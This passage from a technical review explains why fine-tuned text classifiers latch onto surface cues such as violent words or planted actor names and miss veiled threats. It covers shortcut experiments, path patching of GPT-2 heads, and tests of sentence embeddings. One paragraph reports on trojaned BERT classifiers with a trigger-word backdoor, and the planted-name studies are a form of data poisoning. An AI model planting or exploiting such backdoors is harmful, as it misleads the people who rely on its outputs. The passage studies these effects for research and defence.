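This evidence has a large gap for indirect speech acts, though. Lovering and colleagues' language test sets had no examples of the target without the cue, because such sentences are often hard to generate. The language experiments therefore measured the equivalent of false alarms on harmless messages with violent words. Lovering and colleagues tested the equivalent of missed veiled threats only with number sequences. Their language experiments were also about grammar, and they note that a correlation doesn't establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature.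 One way to test for causation would be to make the target more extractable with some intermediate training and see whether the model then needs fewer cue-only examples.

### Why the easier feature wins

A toy classifier shows how fine-tuning can rely on a surface cue even when the embedding contains the information needed to identify threats. Suppose each embedding has two numbers. The first is 3 if the message contains a violent word and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the message is a threat and 0 otherwise. The training data contain only open threats with violent words and harmless messages without them. The output layer has a constant and one weight for each number, and both weights start at zero.

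Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the number it multiplies. The weight on the first number is therefore always three times the weight on the second. Each number's contribution to the score is the number times its weight, so the violent word contributes nine times as much as the threat.

Suppose training ends when open threats score +4 and harmless messages score −4. Of the 8-point difference, 7.2 points come from the violent word and 0.8 from the threat. A harmless message with a violent word then scores −4 + 7.2 = 3.2, which the classifier converts to a 96% probability of a threat. A veiled threat scores −4 + 0.8 = −3.2, which it converts to 4%. The threat feature alone would have classified both messages correctly, and a probe trained on veiled threats would find it quickly.

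Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, show mathematically how pretraining can create this sort of imbalance. They analysed diagonal linear networks, a very simple kind in which every input feature has its own coefficient, the product of two weights. Usually many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues derived a penalty for each set and proved that training ends at the one with the lowest penalty. In one limiting case, the penalty is

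Σ *β*ᵢ² / |*b*ᵢ|,

where *b*ᵢ is feature *i*'s coefficient after pretraining and *β*ᵢ is its coefficient after fine-tuning. A feature that was strong after pretraining is cheap to reuse.

For example, when a cue and an act always occur together, any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit the data. If the pretrained coefficients are 9 for the cue and 1 for the act, the penalty is lowest when the cue's coefficient is 0.9 and the act's is 0.1. This is the same nine-to-one split as in the toy classifier.

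In another limiting case, the penalty is Σ |*β*ᵢ|. Pretraining then makes no difference, and training favours solutions that use few features. Anguita and colleagues proved that a network can't benefit fully from both pretraining and this preference for few features, and that the size of the initial weights in different layers determines the balance between them. Experiments with image classifiers and with transformers doing modular arithmetic broadly agreed with the theory.

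They didn't test text classifiers or shortcuts. Applying the theory to a threat detector also assumes that pretrained BERT represents word identity strongly and speech acts weakly. That seems likely, since BERT is pretrained to predict words, but someone would have to measure it.

### Frequent words and early learning

Du and colleagues looked for the same preference in classifiers fine-tuned on real text. They scored how strongly each word *w* in the training data is tied to a label *y* with a quantity called local mutual information:

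LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) · log(*p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*)).

The logarithm is large if the word makes the label much more likely, and the factor in front is large if the word and the label often occur together. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs with one of them in 5% of all cases and doubles that label's probability scores 0.035. A word that guarantees a label but occurs in only 0.01% of cases scores 0.0001. High scores therefore go mostly to common words, such as "not", and to punctuation and numbers.

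Du and colleagues then estimated how much each word in a training example had contributed to the classifier's prediction. In 25.3% of the MNLI examples, the word that contributed most was among the 5% of words with the highest scores. This figure is hard to interpret because common words make up much of any sentence, and some would rank first by chance.

They also found that in 94.6% of the contradiction examples, the most important word was in the second sentence of the pair. Whether two sentences contradict each other depends on both, so a classifier that mostly uses one of them is probably relying on how annotators worded it. People asked to write contradictions tend to use words such as "never".

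The timing of learning is consistent with reliance on surface cues. Du and colleagues split the MNLI training examples into a half with strong shortcuts and a half without. When training began with the shortcut half, validation accuracy rose quickly, then fell when training moved to the harder half. This evidence is partly circular, because they counted an example as more shortcut-like if the classifier's use of its words changed little after the first pass through the data. They also kept the encoder frozen during that first pass, so the early gains came from what the new layers could extract from BERT's pretrained representation.

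They also planted a shortcut in the training set by putting a double quotation mark in front of the second sentence in 10% of the entailment examples and in no other examples. When they added the same mark to every test pair, the classifier labelled all of them "entailment", so its accuracy was 100% on true entailments and 0% on everything else.

On ordinary test pairs without the quotation mark, the classifier still scored 82.0%, compared with 82.4% for one trained on the original data, probably because 90% of the entailment examples in training had no mark. The training data had plenty of act-only examples (entailment without the mark) but no cue-only ones (the mark without entailment). The classifier therefore produced a huge number of false alarms but few extra misses. If nearly every threat in a training set contained a violent word, the classifier would instead miss threats without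 one.

### Whether unused information survives fine-tuning

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used several datasets with known shortcuts to test whether a new output layer could recover the unused information. They fine-tuned a network as usual, then replaced its last layer with one trained on held-out data in which the cue no longer predicted the label, keeping the rest of the network fixed.

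One of the datasets, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. The cue is a mention of a demographic group, such as women or Muslims. In the training data, 16% of the comments with such a mention are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. Izmailov and colleagues divided the comments into four groups by label and cue and reported the lowest of the four accuracies. Retraining the last layer of a BERT classifier raised this worst-group accuracy from 61.0% to 78.8%. On MNLI, where the cue is a negation word, it rose from 67.5% to 72.6%.

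Training methods designed to reduce reliance on cues initially outperformed ordinary fine-tuning. But after Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of both kinds of model, the difference nearly disappeared. The methods had mostly improved how the last layer weighted the features, and ordinary fine-tuning had produced embeddings about as good.

Toxic comments that mention no group are act-only examples for this cue, and they make up 5% of the training data. CivilComments is therefore one of the closer tests of the problem with veiled threats, though still not very close, because a comment can insult someone openly without mentioning any group. Part of the improvement may also come simply from rebalancing the data. Only 11% of the training comments are toxic, while the data for the new layer had equal numbers from each group, which would make the classifier more likely to label any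 comment toxic.

Experiments on artificial tasks also suggest that fine-tuning leaves many of a network's earlier abilities in place. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built networks that could count how often a letter occurred in a string, then fine-tuned them to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the new letter's count always exceeded the old letter's by a fixed amount, so a network could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding that amount. When the shortcut was simple enough, the networks tended to use it. They found that fine-tuning usually added only a thin "wrapper" around the old ability. A linear probe could still recover the original answer, and a few more steps of training brought the old behaviour back.

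In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text with the omitted rules, but they could still interpret those rules in their input. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

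Luo and colleagues attribute the suppression of the behaviour to a consistent push from the training data, and the decay of the internal representation to random variation between batches, which slowly moves the weights. The time to suppression was proportional to 1/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate (the size of each training step), and the time to forgetting was proportional to 1/*η*². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time to suppression and quadruples the time to forgetting, which leaves a longer period in which the information is unused but recoverable. A penalty that kept the weights close to their pretrained values could prevent the forgetting altogether.

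They found a similar sequence in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English. The model largely stopped writing in French long before step 100, and its representation of French deteriorated only after that. Fine-tuning a classifier can take many more steps. Three passes through 10,000 messages in batches of 32 take about 940. The figures don't transfer directly, because the learning rate and the task both matter, but a fine-tuned threat detector may have lost some of the information its encoder started with.

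Tsoy and Konstantinov give another reason for doubt. They trained image classifiers on pictures with a planted cue, such as a digit in the corner that usually matched the correct category. To measure how much each part of the network contributed to errors on clean images, they trained some layers on these pictures and the rest on clean ones. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the cue, and the later layers by losing features that would have been useful without it. If text encoders behave the same way, some of the loss of useful features would occur near the layer that produces the embedding.

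These results are compatible with those of Izmailov and colleagues, because a new last layer can recover a lot of accuracy even if fine-tuning has removed some of the information.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the case that fine-tuning causes classifiers to miss indirect speech acts has four premises:

1. In the training data, the cue and the harmful act mostly occur together, and few correctly labelled examples contain the act without the cue.
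2. The cue is easier to extract from the pretrained encoder than the act is.
3. Under these conditions, fine-tuning produces a classifier that depends on the cue.
4. A classifier that depends on the cue misses acts performed without it.

A fifth premise is needed to conclude that the information is present but unused:

5. The fine-tuned embeddings still contain enough information to detect those acts.

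Research on sarcasm gives some support for the first premise. Sarcasm researchers have trained models on posts that their writers had tagged with "/s". *CEI* (2026), a benchmark for pragmatic reasoning, reports that comparison with author-supplied labels showed these models had learned markers that differ substantially from how speakers intend sarcasm. This suggests that convenient training labels can favour surface markers, though it doesn't show what proportion of examples in any set of threats are act-only.

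The evidence for the second premise is indirect. Sun and colleagues found small margins over a lexical baseline for implicit meaning, which could mean that such meaning is hard to extract from the embedding or that it is missing. Testing the premise directly would require measuring the MDL of a cue and of an indirect act in the same encoder.

The third has the best experimental support, but only from experiments on grammar, sentence pairs and number sequences. None of these experiments varied the cue-only rate for an indirect request or threat. The fourth is true by definition if the classifier uses only the cue. Real classifiers use many features at once, so how many indirect acts they miss has to be measured, and Lovering and colleagues measured the equivalent only for number sequences.

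For the fifth, the nearest test is the toxic comments in CivilComments, which needn't be indirect. Bihani and colleagues attributed their grooming classifier's errors to learned surface associations. That explanation is therefore plausible, but it depends on several steps that these experiments tested only on other kinds of meaning.

Researchers could test the shortcut explanation directly by adapting Lovering and colleagues' design to messages whose senders' purposes are known. They would measure how easily threats and violent words can each be extracted from the encoder's representations, fine-tune the encoder with different proportions of cue-only and act-only examples, and test it on veiled threats. If a modest number of act-only examples let the classifier catch veiled threats worded differently from those in training, that would support the explanation. If the classifier still missed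 them after thousands of such examples, the encoder or the input would be the more likely cause.

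## How a single name decides the label inside a network

In most of these experiments, researchers inferred a classifier's reliance on a cue from its outputs. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, followed a cue through the network to the label, using an actor's name in a film review.

Researchers planted two actors' names in a set of 24,862 film reviews, so that one name went with praise and the other with criticism. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model that processes text from left to right, to classify the reviews as positive or negative. Who appears in a film doesn't settle whether the reviewer liked it, so a classifier that bases its label on the name is using a shortcut. To measure the effect, they tested GPT-2 on reviews whose sentiment conflicted with the name, such as a harsh review containing the name associated with praise.

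### A cue in 0.3% of the reviews

Planting names in only 72 reviews, about 0.3% of the total, lowered accuracy by 33 points when the name contradicted the review. (*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* mistakenly gives this share as 0.03% in one place.) With names planted in 1% of the reviews, or about 250, GPT-2 misclassified nearly all reviews that contradicted the name.

The effect is large for such a rare word. Du and colleagues' measure of how strongly a word is tied to a label gives higher scores to common words, so the name could easily be missing from a list of the highest-scoring words.

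GPT-2 probably relied on the name because it was easily extractable and nothing in training discouraged its use. The other 99.7% of reviews trained GPT-2 to recognise praise and criticism, but did not train it to ignore the name. When the name matched its label only 80% of the time, the loss shrank to about 4 points. The mismatched reviews, which are cue-only examples, reduced the reliance on the name without removing it.

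A cue like this could make a threat detector miss threats as well as raise false alarms. Suppose "nice" and "lovely" appear mostly in harmless training messages. In "Nice shop. It would be a shame if something happened to it", the word "nice" would then count towards "not a threat", and there is no violent word to count the other way. The classifier might miss the threat even if it had partly detected it.

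### Following the name with path patching

GPT-2 moves information between tokens through attention heads, small units that work in parallel within each layer. For each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. It then adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the token's own vector. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in total.

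An attention head may give a name a lot of weight without affecting the label, so attention weights alone don't show which heads matter. Path patching tests whether a head matters by changing one connection at a time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to study how GPT-2 small identifies which of two people a sentence refers to, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed it into a general method for testing claims about which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

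The method needs two texts that differ only in the cue, such as the same review with a planted name and with an ordinary one. To test whether an early head passes information about the name to a later head, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the network on the review with the planted name and store every head's output.
2. Do the same for the review with the ordinary name.
3. Run the first review again, but give the early head its output from the second. Hold the other heads at their stored values, so that the change can't travel through them, and record what the later head now computes.
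4. Run the first review once more, changing only the later head to the recorded value, and measure how far the label scores move.

If the scores change a lot, the connection between the two heads carries information about the name that affects the label. Researchers usually start at the output, find the heads that affect it directly, then work backwards to the components that feed those heads.

### From the name to the label

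In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the early layers add features beyond the spelling to the name's vector. A few attention heads near the end of the network then use these features to push GPT-2 towards "positive" or "negative". The main ones are heads 6 and 10 in layer 10 and head 2 in layer 11, the last two layers when counting from zero. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision because it happens before GPT-2 has processed the whole review.

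Restoring only this circuit's activity reproduced 57% of the name's effect on the label in one class and 69% in the other. The circuit therefore carries most of the effect, but not all of it.

These percentages depend partly on how the test switches off the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor choices about how to do this can change such scores a lot. The figures are therefore better evidence that a few heads matter a great deal than of the exact share of the effect those heads carry.

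### Finding the cue without knowing it in advance

Eshuijs and colleagues knew which names they had planted, but a developer usually doesn't know which shortcuts a classifier has learned. Their method for finding them, head-based token attribution, traces the push from a label head back to individual words. This is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens. Leaving aside a rescaling step, its push towards "positive" is

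Σ *a*ⱼ (*d* · *V h*ⱼ),

where *h*ⱼ is the vector of token *j* when it enters the head, *a*ⱼ is the weight that the head gives it, and *V* is the head's own table of weights for transforming vectors. The vector *d* is the direction that raises the score for "positive" relative to "negative". Each term in the sum is one token's contribution.

For example, suppose a head gives the "good" actor's name a weight of 0.6 and the word "dull" a weight of 0.1. If the expression in brackets is 5 for the name and −3 for "dull", the name contributes 3.0 and "dull" contributes −0.3. The name outweighs "dull", even though only "dull" expresses an opinion.

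Eshuijs and colleagues compared their method, head-based token attribution, with two established ones. LIME removes words from a text and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, while integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each word as the input goes from a blank baseline to the full text. Both explain the final prediction, whereas head-based token attribution explains an intermediate step. It detected the planted names effectively. Someone still has to decide which high-scoring words are shortcuts, because "awful" would also score highly in a classifier that worked properly.

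### Disabling the heads

If a few heads carry the shortcut, disabling them might repair the classifier without retraining. In the repair experiment, contradictory names lowered accuracy by about 30 points, and disabling the label heads reduced that drop to about 6 points. But accuracy on negative reviews with the "good" actor was still down by about 11 points.

GPT-2 could tell praise from criticism in most of these reviews once the heads that responded to the name were disabled, which is good evidence that the information was present but unused.

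Eshuijs and colleagues note that other heads may compensate when some are missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that heads already oppose each other in the intact network. In the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two people, seven heads that responded predictably to the removal of others had been opposing other heads before the removal. Disabling a head can therefore change what other heads contribute, so the change in accuracy doesn't measure that head's contribution alone. In this case, later heads have little room to compensate because the label heads are in the last two layers, but the name can still affect the label by other routes.

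### What changes in a sentence encoder

Unlike a BERT-type sentence encoder, GPT-2 passes information to each token only from earlier tokens and has no pooling step, so the label depends on the information that has reached the end of the text. In an encoder with mean pooling, a name can affect the embedding directly from its own position, without any attention head moving the information elsewhere.

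The closest evidence comes from *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026), which applied path patching to five sentence encoders used for search. These encoders embed the query and document separately and score the match from the two embeddings. The test documents came in versions that differed only in their gender terms, such as "men", "women" or a neutral word, and the encoders often scored these versions differently.

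As in GPT-2, the signal began at the word itself and passed through a small group of late attention heads. In the encoders based on DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, the strongest effects came from two heads in the final layer. In MiniLM, a smaller model, the effect was instead spread over more heads.

The pooling method changed how information from the gendered word reached the embedding. In an encoder that keeps only the start marker's vector, the later layers appeared to move this information to the marker. With mean pooling, it stayed at the gendered word and entered the embedding from there. A search for label heads limited to one final position, which would make sense in GPT-2, could miss this second route.

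Replacing the outputs of the late heads with their averages reduced the score differences overall, but not for some of the pairs with the largest differences. In many of those pairs, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?" The same heads also helped match words between query and document. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads combine several signals and aren't a dedicated gender circuit, so disabling them could also worsen search results.

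Other cues may not be concentrated in a few heads. *MechIR* (2025) added query words to documents and found that no single head responded strongly in an encoder that processes the query and document separately. Several heads responded consistently in a model that processes them together. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) also used path patching on a model that processes both texts together, to trace how it matches words. A classifier for single messages has no second text to match, so these results are only a rough guide to where its cues would be.

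### Single heads in toxicity classifiers

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) examines which heads are important in classifiers closer to a threat detector. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw, a dataset of comments written by people, and ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about minority groups, many of them subtly hateful. They then set each of the 144 heads to zero in turn and recorded the accuracy on ordinary test texts.

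| Classifier | Accuracy with all heads | Accuracy without the most important head |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 78.4% | 73.3% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 79.9% | 68.3% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.0% | 85.4% |

They attribute this to words predicting the label better in Jigsaw, while ToxiGen requires more nuanced processing. That fits the idea that a classifier can detect open insults with one specialised head but needs many heads for subtler ones. However, the datasets also differ in who wrote the texts and in how many are toxic, and the experiment doesn't show that the important Jigsaw heads respond to particular words. It does suggest that a developer may find no single head responsible for errors on indirect texts.

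Even a cue that depends on one planted word can be hard to remove. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) examined BERT sentiment classifiers trained to give the wrong label whenever a certain word appeared. Many attention heads, especially in the last three layers, shifted their attention to that word. Disabling them recovered only part of the lost accuracy. One possible reason this repair was weaker than Eshuijs and colleagues' is that these classifiers had to learn to override the rest of the review, whereas the names in Eshuijs and colleagues' training data agreed with it.

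### A violent word is a harder cue to remove than a name

A planted name is useful in an experiment because the researcher controls how often it occurs and which label it goes with, but real cues are messier. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) criticises single-word shortcuts as unrealistically simple and also tests cues spread over synonyms, writing style and concepts. If a classifier associates a hostile style with threats, there might be no single token for head-based token attribution to find.

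A cue can predict the label in the data without affecting the classifier. *UNMASK* tested for this by editing cues out of texts without changing the meaning, then checking whether the predictions changed. On MNLI, BERT relied on nine of ten candidate cues and RoBERTa on six. On ordinary sentiment data, *UNMASK* found no cue that the classifiers relied on. Planting names therefore shows what a network can do with a nearly perfect cue, but not how often it finds one in real reviews.

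Shortcut heads arise even when no one plants a shortcut. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that language models often complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The word "cannot" did lower their preference for "bird", so part of the network was processing the negation, but another part outweighed it. Disabling some attention modules largely restored the expected answers, and the paper traces the bias to pretraining.

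Words like "burn" are difficult because a good threat detector needs them. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish cues that are irrelevant to the label from cues that help determine it in combination with the rest of the text. An actor's name in a review is the first kind, since changing it leaves the review's opinion intact. "Burn" is the second kind. Changing "burn down" to "repaint" in "I'm going to burn down your shop" removes the threat, even though "burn" alone isn't enough to make a message threatening.

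Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a large RoBERTa model on sentence pairs and gradually erased information from its representation, one cue at a time. Erasing a planted "!!" had little effect on accuracy. Erasing the word overlap between the two sentences greatly reduced accuracy on pairs where the overlap was misleading, because the model needed to combine it with other information to get them right. Similarly, disabling a head that responds to "burn" might stop false alarms about the fire brigade's old barn, but it could also make the classifier miss open threats.

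## What sentence embeddings capture before fine-tuning

Stopping a classifier from relying on "burn" helps only if its embeddings contain better information. To catch the shop message, for example, the classifier needs information about what the sender is doing. Whether the embeddings contain it depends largely on the pairs of texts the encoder was trained on before it was fine-tuned to detect threats.

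### What the training data reward

Sun and colleagues describe three main kinds of labelled training data, none of which includes labels for why a person wrote a sentence. Two of them, rated pairs and entailment pairs, were also used to train Sentence-BERT. The similarity ratings mostly reflect whether one sentence paraphrases the other, and many entailment pairs, such as "A boy is jumping on a skateboard" and "The boy does a skateboarding trick", differ only in wording. The third kind, search datasets, dominates large-scale training and matches queries with passages that answer them. These passages are on the query's topic and often share words with it.

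Developers usually train on matching pairs with a contrastive loss, which compares the true match with the other texts in the same batch. For a query *q*, its matching passage *p*₁ and the other passages *p*₂ to *p*ₙ, the loss is

−log( exp(*s*(*q*, *p*₁)/*γ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*q*, *p*ⱼ)/*γ*) ),

where *s* is cosine similarity, *γ* is a small constant and the sum covers all *n* passages. Suppose *γ* is 0.05, the batch has 100 passages on 100 different topics, and the encoder represents nothing but topic. The matching passage might score 0.8 and the others 0.2. The loss is then about 0.0006, so the encoder would gain almost nothing by representing anything else.

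Now suppose the query is "How can I help my staff join a union?" and the batch also contains a passage on how to keep staff from joining one. An encoder that represents only topic gives both passages a score of 0.8, and the loss rises to 0.69. Texts like the second passage, called hard negatives, train the encoder to separate the two purposes. Developers search for hard negatives, but Sun and colleagues judge that this work has largely reinforced literal matching.

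### Shared nouns, shared verbs and swapped roles

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, measured what such training produces. They filled sentence templates with combinations of a few words to make sentences like "The cat quickly vanishes." and "A star slowly moves!" The simplest template produced 256 sentences, or 32,640 pairs. They computed the cosine similarity of each pair's embeddings, then used linear regression to predict it from the features the two sentences shared. They chose the word combinations so that these features were statistically independent, which makes the regression coefficients directly comparable.

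They tested two sentence encoders already trained on more than a billion text pairs, from sources such as Reddit conversations and duplicate questions. For comparison, they also averaged the token vectors of ordinary BERT. The numbers below show how much each shared feature raised the similarity, in standard deviations. MPNet is one of the two encoders, and the other gave similar results.

| The two sentences share | MPNet | Averaged BERT |
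|---|---|---|
| Subject noun | 2.26 | 1.27 |
| Verb | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Adverb | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Final punctuation | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Article | 0.07 | 0.37 |

"The cat quickly vanishes." and "A cat slowly moves!" share only the noun, which adds 2.26 in MPNet. "The dog quickly vanishes." shares everything except the noun with the first sentence, and those shared features add 0.74 + 0.33 + 0.24 + 0.07 = 1.38. MPNet therefore tends to place the two cat sentences closer together, although they describe different actions. Averaged BERT reverses the order, with 1.27 for the noun and 2.24 for the other features, partly because it gives so much weight to the full stop.

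Nikolaev and Padó tested whether the similarity MPNet assigns to two sentences depends on who did what to whom. They first used sentences with two nouns, such as "The cat quickly chases the dog." Sharing both nouns in the same roles raised similarity by 2.98 standard deviations. Sharing both nouns with the roles swapped, so that the dog chases the cat, raised it by 2.85. Sharing the verb added only 0.73. In sentences with three nouns ("The cat happily sells the dog to the rat"), accounting for whether the nouns were in the same positions increased the explained variation in similarity from 74.4% to 74.5%.

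Nikolaev and Padó also tested whether nouns mattered only because they were the subjects and objects. They used sentences like "Abandoning the project was a big mistake", where the subject is built on a verb. The nouns "project" and "mistake" still counted for slightly more than "abandoning". But the regression explained only half of the variation in these sentences, so the pattern is less clear.

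They suggest that the cause is the training data rather than the network's design. Questions and online discussions often return to the same people and things, but what is said about them varies more. If so, the shop message probably lies close to ordinary compliments about shops. However, the experiments used short artificial sentences and compared identical words with unrelated ones. They didn't test synonyms, so they can't distinguish an encoder's sensitivity to words from its sensitivity to what the words refer to.

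### Why opposites land close together

Wording makes the problem worse, because people can often reverse a sentence's meaning by changing one word, while paraphrasing it means replacing nearly all of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this in a small set of instructions. Natural reversals shared about 72% of their distinct tokens with the original, and faithful rewrites shared about 6%. One reversal, which changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients reporting chest tightness, had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original. A deployed check that was supposed to flag a change of meaning when similarity fell below 0.60 missed all 56 reversals in the test, including this one.

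Frias tested the encoders more fairly by comparing reversals and paraphrases that shared the same proportion of tokens with the original. With the two strongest of nine encoder set-ups, a randomly chosen paraphrase scored higher than a randomly chosen reversal 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The encoder in the deployed check was close to chance on a broader version of this comparison. These figures are rough because each condition had only ten pairs, but they suggest that some embeddings distinguish opposites and that word overlap usually hides this.

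*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a larger test. It used a program to turn a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, change one element, and write a new sentence from the result. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" could become "The tiger bites the snake", which shares more words with the original than a true paraphrase such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" does. The 29 encoders tested scored the altered sentence at least as similar to the original as the paraphrase in 20.8% of role swaps, 29.2% of negations and 31.0% of antonym replacements.

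The encoders therefore ranked most role swaps correctly, which is better than Nikolaev and Padó's coefficients suggest. Clumsy wording may have helped them, because an encoder might give a clumsy sentence a lower similarity regardless of its meaning. Two human judges rated between a third and a half of the altered sentences as less fluent than the originals.

Newer encoders, including Google's EmbeddingGemma, still make these errors. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) extended the method to more than 275 languages by testing whether a translation was closer to the original English or to an altered version. Explicit negation was now the easiest change to detect, but role swaps and antonyms were harder, and larger encoders built from language models did no better than smaller ones. In one dataset, average performance fell by 16% from single sentences to paragraphs in which only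 one sentence was altered. A veiled threat inside a long, friendly message may be hard to detect for the same reason.

### Implied requests, and what distance can't show

*Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to an indirect speech act than negations and role swaps, which change the literal meaning. It examined whether an encoder placed a direct request, such as "I want to order a pizza", nearer to an implied request ("I am really hungry") or to a refusal ("I don't want to order pizza"). GPT-4 wrote the implied requests and the refusals. Human annotators agreed that 52 of 59 sampled implied requests conveyed the intended purpose.

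The four encoders placed the implied request nearer to the direct request than the refusal in only 2.0% to 3.9% of cases, mostly because the refusal shares more words with the direct request. Even when another direct request, such as "I need pizza", replaced the implied one, the encoders placed it nearer than the refusal in only 19% to 24% of cases. Measuring from the implied request instead removes much of the refusal's advantage, because "I am really hungry" shares few words with either pizza sentence. The encoders then placed the direct request nearer than the refusal in 67% to 71% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The embeddings therefore seem to contain some information about the implied purpose.

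A poor result on a distance test doesn't show that information is missing, as BERT's start-marker vector illustrated. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compared different ways of getting a sentence vector from the same network. In two BERT-type networks, the start marker's vector was almost at right angles to the average of the token vectors, but linear probes on the two kinds of vector performed about equally well on many of 216 linguistic tasks. In RoBERTa, the two vectors were close together, but the probes' results differed greatly.

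Probing also leads to a different conclusion about roles. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) generated 29,645 sentences like "the carpenter will see the magician" from 77 occupations and five verbs, then trained linear probes on frozen embeddings from three recent encoders. The probes identified the subject correctly at least 99% of the time and the object at least 96% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. So embeddings can distinguish the carpenter seeing the magician from the reverse.

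The subject always came first in these sentences, so the probes may have recovered word order rather than roles. Testing them on passive sentences would distinguish the two. Either word order or roles would be enough to tell these sentences apart, so a classifier that confused them would be failing to use information it had.

### Seven tests of implied meaning

Sun and colleagues ran the broadest test of implied meaning in frozen embeddings. They compared 14 embedding models with a lexical baseline that used only token counts. For most tasks, they trained a simple classifier on the frozen embeddings. For five multiple-choice tasks, they picked the answer whose embedding was most similar to the question's.

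Three of the seven datasets come from a pragmatics benchmark. They cover implicature, presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted, as "Sam quit smoking" takes for granted that Sam used to smoke) and reference, which includes working out what words like "here" refer to. The other four cover stance towards three American politicians, indirect hate speech, social bias, and the political leaning of news articles.

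The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Sentence-BERT" here means a small encoder with 23 million weights, trained by the Sentence-BERT method. Stella, with 435 million weights, had the highest average of the encoders not built from large language models.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Word counts | Sentence-BERT | Stella | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature | 48.5 | 56.5 | 61.7 | 72.1 | 80.3 |
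| Presupposition | 54.1 | 75.3 | 72.8 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| Reference | 38.8 | 48.2 | 55.7 | 59.6 | 70.4 |
| Stance | 51.3 | 73.4 | 72.9 | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Implicit hate | 27.5 | 59.6 | 60.8 | 60.4 | 67.1 |
| Social bias | 59.2 | 80.7 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| Political leaning | 34.5 | 41.6 | 47.9 | 54.4 | 71.5 |
| Average | 44.8 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 69.8 | 75.2 |

The best model differs from row to row. GTE-Qwen, which is built from a large language model, has the highest average, 75.2%. Two other models, one also built from a large language model and one sold by OpenAI, are within half a point.

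The best embeddings do much better than word counts on some tasks that require implicit understanding. On implicature, the top score is almost 24 points higher, with less than half as many errors, and on political leaning the gain is 30 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that even the best embeddings improve only marginally on word counts in such tasks, but that is true only of weaker models such as Sentence-BERT, which gained 2.6 points on average and did worse than word counts on presupposition and stance. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the problem as "not complete failure, but uneven generalization".

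The implicature gain is somewhat inflated because the word-count classifier scored 12.5% on the sarcasm task, far below the 51.0% for random guessing. A classifier can score that low if it learns a pattern that is reversed in the test data. The word-count classifier also scored below chance on one of the figurative-language tasks. If it had scored at chance on both tasks, the best model's lead on implicature would have been about 18 points instead of 24, which is still substantial. All eight of the smaller encoders also scored below chance on sarcasm, so their improvement over word counts there isn't evidence that they captured sarcasm.

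A large gain can also come from better use of surface cues. The task closest to indirect speech acts is to classify utterances as direct or indirect. GTE-Qwen got 100% right, but word counts alone got 81.2%, so many of the answers must have been predictable from the wording. Sun and colleagues suspect that embeddings do best where the implied meaning goes with recurring phrases, and less well where it depends on context.

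Another pair of tasks offers better evidence that the larger models capture some implied meaning. Both tasks involve classifying a response, but the input in the second also states what the response implies. This extra text raised accuracy from 72.4% to 83.1% for Sentence-BERT and from 69.4% to 78.2% for word counts. It didn't help any of the three models built from language models, the best of which scored 89.3% without it and 88.6% with it. One explanation is that their embeddings already contained most of what the extra text supplied, while Sentence-BERT's did not.

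For harmful content, the gains are smaller. On implicit hate, word counts averaged 59.6% and the best model 67.1%, but those averages mix three tasks: detecting hate, classifying its type and identifying its target. On detection alone, the best model reached 80.2%, while the frozen Sentence-BERT encoder reached 73.2%, slightly below the 74.5% for word counts.

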